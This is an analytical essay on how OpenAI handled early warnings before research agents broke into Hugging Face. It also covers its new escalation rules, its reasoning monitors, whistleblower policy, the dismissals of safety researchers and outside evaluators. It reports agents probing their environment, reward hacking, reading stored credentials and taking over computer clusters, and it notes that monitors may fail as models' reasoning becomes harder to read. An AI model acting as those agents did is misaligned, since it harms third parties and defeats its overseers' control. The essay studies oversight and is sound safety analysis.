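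According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. He argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow larger as the systems become more capable.

Robinson's complaint is about too little prevention rather than about blame. The company Robinson describes does look for problems and fix them, which is much of what error management means. But when a failure harms another company, as this one did, the company that caused it is learning from harm done to someone else.

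OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI described mostly technical controls and said little about the pace of launches. It seems to see the problem as partly cultural, because the incident reportedly led it to re-evaluate its internal safety culture.

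Robinson's job let him see launches closely, but not necessarily how security alerts were handled. OpenAI's accounts mention no deadline behind the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The model that caused most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on it directly. But OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long interruption could have delayed other products. It resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system, which left little time to understand what had happened.

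After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. Executives will evidently slow down when they see a clear danger. Nobody outside the company knows whether they would have done so in June, when the signs were easier to explain away. OpenAI launched the 2025 GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease, which is a reason to doubt that they would have.

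### Getting used to strange behaviour

Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster suggests another possibility, that staff had seen so much odd behaviour from models that it no longer alarmed them. AI researchers are familiar with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who regularly sees reward hacking could easily take a message board for another example of it.

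OpenAI later reviewed old records and found that cheating had become more frequent during the training runs that led to the research model, and that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them. Nobody had measured this trend at the time, so it could not have made people complacent, although individual cases might have.

Vaughan's explanation requires that the same people, or at least people who talk to each other, saw repeated signs and gradually stopped reacting. In OpenAI's account, the signs seem more scattered. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff came across it in June, and the leaders of the July response did not know about it. Each group may have treated what it saw as a single oddity, though someone who knew of all the observations would probably have been worried. The distinction matters because restoring standards would address complacency among staff,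 but scattered information needs to be brought together. Messages between staff in May and June could show which happened, but OpenAI has not published them.

On present evidence, scattered information and unclear rules for stopping explain the most about how the company handled the warnings. Launch pressure and habituation are plausible explanations, but they rest on general descriptions of the company rather than evidence about these decisions. Fear of blame has the least support, though investigators could easily have missed it if they did not ask about it.

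### The new escalation procedure

OpenAI announced a new procedure with its August report. Some of it was already in use, and the company was still developing the rest. For the most serious alerts from its automated monitors, it works as follows:

1. **Detection.** Software reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and flags signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security.
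2. **Notification.** A system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
3. **Paging.** If the alert is among the most severe, for example because a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. They may end the experiment.
4. **Pausing.** If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.
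5. **Restarting.** The company plans to specify who may approve a restart, as well as who may stop a run, isolate systems and notify affected parties.

The notification and the judgement each have a 30-minute limit, so an hour could pass between the flag and the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

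The main change is that responders would need proof that it was safe to continue a test, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. A responder who pauses a test can also point to the rule if colleagues complain, which lowers the personal risk of stopping. In the example above, the company has replaced the responder's threshold of 50% with one close to zero.

The events of 19 July suggest what the rule could achieve. If responders had been paged at the first alert and had paused the tests 30 minutes later, the pause would have come at about 12:33, five hours before they actually began stopping the tests. During those five hours, agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys and took control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers. This comparison assumes that someone would have immediately recognized the alert as severe. The alert also came from a security tool, while OpenAI describes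 the 30-minute rule in connection with its monitors of models' reasoning.

It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders knew that the agents' activity was real, so the alert was not strictly false. But if they thought that probing a network was normal for a hacking test, they might have called it a false alarm and carried on. The rule will work only if staff agree on what a false alarm is, and the severity triggers are meant to help with that. They list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get past a boundary, both of which were visible in May.

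| Change | Stage of reporting it acts on | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Wider automated monitoring | Noticing | Mistakes by staff that leave no trace in a model's reasoning or actions |
| Severity triggers | Judging whether something is reportable | Behaviour that nobody thought to list |
| The 30-minute rule | Deciding whether to stop | Less severe alerts, and real ones that staff dismiss too quickly |
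| A list of teams that must take part | Passing the news on | Whether those teams have the time and authority to act |
| Named decision rights | Acting on the report, including restarts | Whether the person with the right to stop a test feels free to use it |

OpenAI puts particular emphasis on monitoring, and says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. An employee team had already seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks before it. Earlier detection by the monitors would have helped, but not much if the people who received the alert had again decided to continue.

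The monitors may also become less reliable. They depend on models writing out their reasoning in a form that people and software can follow, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this is getting harder with the most advanced models. If that continues, OpenAI will again depend more on employees to report anything odd they notice. The new procedure is supposed to cover employees' reports as well as software alerts, but in its two accounts OpenAI doesn't promise to protect someone who stops an expensive test and turns out to be wrong. If the first person to do that is treated coldly, others may start finding reasons to call alerts false.

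### Who receives a warning

An escalation rule also needs a stable team to receive warnings. News reports have said that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks from AI models, but OpenAI has denied it. If the reports are right, employees may have lost a group they knew how to reach, with time to follow up on vague concerns. Even if the reports are wrong, staff who believe them may be unsure where to send a warning until someone clarifies.

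OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Superalignment studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led it, said on leaving that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily make reporting worse. Safety specialists who sit with the engineers running the tests might notice more than those in a separate department, and in July the leaders of the response would have benefited from someone who understood model behaviour. But specialists who report to the head of a research project may find it harder to argue for stopping it. OpenAI still has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to its leadership, and a board committee that oversees safety. The warnings of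 May and June apparently stopped well below that level, so neither body would have helped unless someone had told it about them.

### Other developers

Anthropic at first miscategorized its own models' break-ins as closer to operational failures. OpenAI's responders made much the same mistake when they fixed a software flaw but missed what the agents' behaviour meant.

At OpenAI, people saw warning signs at the time but did not pass them on effectively. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, which suggests that nobody had recognized the break-ins when they happened, so better escalation would not have helped.

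Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot have also had incidents of this kind, but neither they nor Google DeepMind seem to have published a comparable account of who knew what and when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI handled its warnings worse than other developers would have. OpenAI's failures to escalate warnings are known partly because OpenAI published them, and a company that published nothing would look better even if its staff also failed to pass warnings on.

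## What happens to employees who raise concerns

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the US House described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI that cited The New York Times, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. If the account is right, pressure to launch mattered more than OpenAI's own reports suggest, and fear did not stop at least two employees from raising concerns, though doing so achieved little.

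An employee with a concern can drop the matter, use a formal channel inside the company, go to the authorities, or talk to outsiders such as journalists and independent researchers. Companies and the law treat these choices very differently.

### OpenAI's formal channel

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. It has separate procedures for misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy, and for AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak monitoring, and failure to follow the company's own framework for catastrophic risks.

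| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work if possible, otherwise Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines it | An investigation team | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
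| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within two business days, normally an update within 30 days | None |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some complaints, 30 to 45 days after the case closes | None |

A complaint about a colleague's expenses comes with a timetable and a fact-finding process, while a warning about a dangerous model does not. OpenAI states that its review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. This approach has some merit, because competent people disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and an inquiry aimed at finding a culprit might discourage them from raising the subject.

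But the review mainly checks who made a decision and what they knew. If the two employees who complained about monitoring had gone to Compliance, it could have found that executives had heard the concern and decided to carry on, and then closed the case. The procedure works best when the people in charge don't know about a danger. If they know and disagree, the employee's main hope is that Compliance will take the matter to the board.

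People who use the Integrity Line can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through it. OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify them. But the content of a report may reveal its author if only a few people worked on the test it describes.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against people because they used the policy, or intended to discourage people from raising concerns. Dismissal, demotion, loss of responsibilities, harassment and a pattern of isolating someone all count. Honest feedback and "performance management" do not. Without some such exception, nobody could criticize the work of an employee who had filed a report. But a manager can easily use a bad evaluation to punish someone, and the policy has no test for telling honest feedback from retaliation. Employees whose concerns turn out to be wrong are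 still protected if their belief was reasonable.

OpenAI's policy is vaguest about complaints against leaders. Compliance checks for conflicts of interest before anyone investigates a misconduct report, and the company may notify the Audit Committee of a serious allegation. But OpenAI names no separate investigator for a case against a senior executive. Investigators normally decide the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and the chief executive's only manager is the board.

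Under the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a route to the board for reports about the officer. Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework directs employees to the company's general channels for concerns, which offer protection from retaliation and the option to remain anonymous.

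### Ratings of written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the promises twelve AI companies made in their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

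Speak-up culture is part of the risk governance score, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any of the other three parts of the scoring. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

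An internal auditor or executive risk officer gives employees someone to tell about a concern who is not also responsible for releasing the product. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

These scores measure what companies have written down. The researchers warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that dismissed everyone who complained could score well if its framework promised not to. A promise made only in a separate employee policy may earn no credit. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines the frameworks in less depth.

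### How employees see the channels

Most evidence on whether AI staff trust these channels comes from people who have left their company or fallen out with it. They have first-hand knowledge, but their views may not be typical of their colleagues.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. He refused, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the dispute, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Such agreements are particularly bad for reporting because they silence people just when managers can no longer fire them and they might otherwise be most candid.

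In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were mostly not illegal. The letter is evidence that some insiders felt blocked, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

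Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is the view of one person, who had already left the company in protest.

Current employees have sometimes spoken up in large numbers. NPR reports that in July 2026 over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. But signing with hundreds of others is safer than reporting a particular manager's decision.

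A confidential survey of all staff would be much better evidence, especially if it asked whether they had ever kept a concern to themselves. It would also help to know how many people have used OpenAI's Integrity Line since it opened in April 2024 and what happened after they did, although a low number could mean either few concerns or little trust in the line.

### The dismissals of October 2026

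On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Two of them dealt with outside researchers as part of their jobs. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

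The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October and gave further details on social media. The table sets out what they say.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still working out |
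| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He shared no company secrets, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

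They also deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor. They say that rumours about a board-level memo were circulating at the company, and that nobody had raised the memo with them.

OpenAI rejects the fired researchers' account. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The researchers had recommended that OpenAI bring in outside evaluators as promised, make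 sure its models can still be monitored, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers.

Later that month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Constantin takes this from earlier press reports and the lawmakers' letter.

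The detail about disappearing messages suggests that both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have objected to how the researchers communicated rather than to their communicating at all. Its January policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. State attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident, so discussing it in self-deleting chats could have caused legal trouble. This explanation is conjecture. Disappearing messages do not prove a leak, and the deleted messages may have contained evidence that would have cleared the sender.

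Nobody outside the dispute knows what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled or who received it. It is also unclear whether a rule against their conduct existed at the time, or whether the company had been enforcing it. METR declined to comment. The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and why this was grounds for dismissal, and asked for answers by 13 November.

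How OpenAI treated other employees would be especially informative. If colleagues often used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the dismissals would look selective. If almost everyone else used approved channels, OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger. Just culture recommends the same comparison for deciding whether to punish an error.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by the advocates Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, the company signed a White House accord that committed it to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came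 two days later. The sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not establish the cause, and any company that works closely with evaluators will sometimes have to enforce limits on what its staff tell them.

### What colleagues may conclude

OpenAI's remaining employees cannot see the evidence either, so they have to guess what the dismissals mean for them. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, describes how a reasonable person would do this. Let π be an employee's initial belief that the company punishes people for close contact with outside safety groups. Let a be the chance of dismissals like these in a company that does so, and d their chance in a company that punishes only real breaches of confidentiality. After hearing the news, the employee's belief should be

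πa / (πa + (1 − π)d)

Take invented values of 20% for π, 30% for a and 10% for d. The belief rises from 20% to 43%.

Dismissals can be enough to stop employees from raising concerns. The engineer deciding whether to report an error risked punishment for concealing it, but employees are seldom penalised for not mentioning a concern. Their decision therefore depends on whether the good that speaking up would do outweighs the expected harm to themselves. Suppose an employee is considering calling an outside evaluator about a worrying test result, and rates the good the call would do at 3 and the harm of losing the job at 10. Before the dismissals, the employee sees a 20% chance of losing the job, so the expected harm is 2 and the employee calls. Afterwards, the perceived chance is 43%, so the expected harm is 4.3 and the employee doesn't call.

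OpenAI's staff would have grounds to keep quiet even if the dismissals were entirely justified. The dismissals may also discourage conduct that OpenAI didn't mean to punish, because people who don't know where the limit is tend to stay well away from it. Wang interpreted the message to colleagues as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

Earlier disputes may have made employees suspicious. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says human resources had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, an account the blogger thezvi repeats in *OpenAI #8*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected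 to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part.

A series of dismissals of safety staff who had raised concerns is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Safety staff handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules. They are also more likely to have raised a concern shortly before any dismissal, because raising concerns is their job.

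The dismissed researchers say the company's communications about their case made staff afraid. This is plausible, given the arithmetic above, but nobody seems to have measured it. The researchers also relied on colleagues who got in touch for any knowledge of the workplace after they left.

A company can limit the damage by explaining the dismissals. If the details convinced staff that any employer would have dismissed the three, a and d would be equal and the employee's belief would stay at 20%. Employers often can't publish such details because of privacy, possible lawsuits or the secrecy of the information itself, but they can still publish the rule. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which it could do without discussing the dismissals.

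### The company's need for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to guard information. Competitors could copy an unreleased training method, and a hostile government could use it. When OpenAI published its policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids, citing national security, except where the law protects a disclosure.

Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues complain that the article in The Information undermined their effort to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. A company that fears leaks is likely to tell fewer employees what it is doing, so fewer would know enough to recognize a failure.

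In practice, it is often hard to raise a concern without revealing confidential information. Someone who warns that a new model design hides the model's reasoning has to describe the design, at least roughly. Employees therefore need to be able to report to people who are allowed to hear confidential information and who don't depend on the executives involved. These may be members of a board committee, a regulator, or an outside evaluator whose contract permits it.

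OpenAI's policy lets employees go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. It does not give them the same freedom to talk to journalists or to nonprofits like METR and Redwood Research. If the dismissed researchers did go beyond their mandate when they talked to outsiders, the policy would not have protected them, even if they spoke out of concern.

### What the law protects

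California, the European Union and the US Congress have each addressed whistleblowers at AI companies, or tried to.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Most other staff; dangers that are serious but not catastrophic |
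| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | Dangers that break no law; most disclosures to the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | AI company employees | "Substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, or a breach of law | It is only a bill |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, note that the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They think it is unclear whether current American law would protect a hypothetical employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body about it. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but the rules for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states,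 though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts.

In California, SB 53 also protects employees who report that a company has broken the act itself. Stelling and colleagues note that the act allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. An employee who sees the company ignore a commitment in the framework can therefore report a breach of law without having to predict a catastrophe. Precise commitments make such reports easier, a benefit that a rating does not capture. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing a test, employees will struggle to show that the company broke it.

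SB 53 also eases the employee's burden of proof. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. Every quarter, they must share reports with their officers and directors, except any the report accuses. These duties fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, but only for reports that fall under the act.

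The EU directive protects far more people, but only for reporting breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees who go to the press only in limited circumstances, which OpenAI lists in an appendix for its European staff. Employees are protected if they already reported the matter and no one took appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. They may also be protected if they fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence.

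The federal bill would cover dangers that are not illegal and do not reach California's threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Both versions would stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026, and any bill this Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

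Even a strong federal law might not have helped Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who go to a superior or a public authority, but much of this dispute concerns conversations with private research groups. The researchers also say they were doing their jobs, not blowing the whistle, and a court would first have to decide whether they had made a protected report.

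## What lets red teams and outside evaluators speak frankly

Testers have less reason than other staff to fear blame for what they find, because a red teamer who makes a model misbehave has done the job well. An engineer who reports a badly configured test, by contrast, may be admitting a mistake. Testers' frankness depends more on whether anyone acts on a finding and who controls its publication. Outside testers also have to consider whether the company will let them test its next model.

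### Who can test, publish and stop a release

The table describes common arrangements. Individual contracts vary.

| | Pay | Access | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Salary | Usually the widest | What the company approves | Can object, but others decide |
| Paid contractors | Fees or computing credits | Early versions of a model, for a limited time | After the company has reviewed a draft | None |
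| Unpaid outside researchers | None | Products that anyone can use | Free, within the law and the company's terms of use | None |
| Evaluators placed inside a company | Often none, though the company covers computing costs | Some internal models, records and staff | Their own report, after redactions | None |

The testers with the most access are the least free to publish. Unpaid researchers can publish almost anything, but they see only the finished product. A company that places evaluators in its offices is trying to give them both wide access and some freedom to publish.

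None of these testers can stop a release, so a finding has to reach someone who can. At OpenAI, that includes the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinizes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models.

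How frankly paid testers can speak depends largely on their contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI described how outside organizations use their own methods to test early versions of its models. According to a summary by the marketing agency Stan Ventures, these testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. It pays them in money or subsidized computing, regardless of what they find. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers who want another contract still have a reason to do so.

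Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, says he was alarmed by how little control OpenAI seemed to have over the model. He bypassed the project's managers and took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. He later learned that he had been removed from the project because he had discussed the model with outsiders. This is only his account, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased model secret.

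There is little broader evidence on red teamers' candour. Research on their experience deals mostly with psychological strain. In a 2025 paper, for example, Sachin Pendse and colleagues compare red teamers with content moderators and actors, because the work involves spending hours thinking up harmful requests. Researchers do not seem to have surveyed red teamers about how often they have softened or withheld a finding.

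### The GPT-4o update and findings without numbers

OpenAI's account of its over-agreeable GPT-4o update shows how a company can hear a warning and overrule it. Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, and gave the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's. In-house experts also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks".

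The experts who felt uneasy about the April 2025 update did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process included no test for flattery. It gave more weight to the good numbers than to the experts' vague unease. OpenAI completed the launch on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

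The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that an update is too flattering. Users would approve of 80% of healthy updates and 90% of flattering ones. Expert testers would feel uneasy about 20% of healthy updates and 60% of flattering ones. The odds of flattery after both results are

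(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.2) = 0.375

or a probability of about 27%. Users' approval raised the odds slightly, while the testers' unease tripled them. A company that treats the approval as reassurance and the unease as a matter of taste has misjudged both. The calculation assumes that the two results are independent of each other, given the kind of update.

The difficulty at OpenAI was weighing testers' unease against measurements. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the testers were afraid to speak. A company can't cancel a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy, because with enough testers, someone always will. But it could ask testers to record their verdicts before they see the metrics, and require anyone who overrules them to explain why in writing. It could also delay the launch briefly while someone designs a test for the concern. For example, a researcher who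 suspects that the model flatters users could give it a series of bad ideas and count how often it praises them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, add tests for flattery, and announce even subtle updates.

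The tests for flattery should catch the same fault if it returns. OpenAI's promise about qualitative evidence matters more for faults that nobody has named yet, and it is harder to check. OpenAI does not seem to have described stopping a launch because of testers' impressions alone. The Astra model that it shelved in October 2026 had failed safety tests, so that decision doesn't show whether OpenAI now gives testers' impressions more weight.

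### The METR and Redwood investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. Two of the three worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the data they first received was incomplete.

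| Visit in 2026 | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Little with confidence, partly because the full set of entries arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | Answers about how it had selected the data, and more time to study it | That the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
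| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already supplied, which it had found with a simple search | That they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |

The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, 15 messages in their sample concerned the attack, and they could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact step at which an agent wrote them.

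This check probably did more for the report than any promise of openness. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could state the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying that a complete set would take substantial extra time to assemble. After the investigators wrote a second draft describing how much was missing, OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set. OpenAI may simply have needed the time, but the prospect of a published report with such a large gap may also have encouraged it.

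OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and the test, including one OpenAI requested on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for remedies. The questions therefore did not cover the decision by on-call staff on 27 June to let the test continue, even though it fell within the agreed dates. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account of how its employees handled the warnings.

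The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

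METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. A company can provide nearly all of that use for far less than a nonprofit would have to pay for it.

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

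In a footnote, METR admits that the wish for good relations with companies influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next serious incident. They stand by their main conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

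The investigators called OpenAI very forthcoming, but a letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI shared data generously on the questions it had agreed to and blocked inquiry into the others.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require redactions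 but cannot veto METR's risk analysis.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give their own accounts of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
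|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people, continuing | Six weeks | Six people, four months |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
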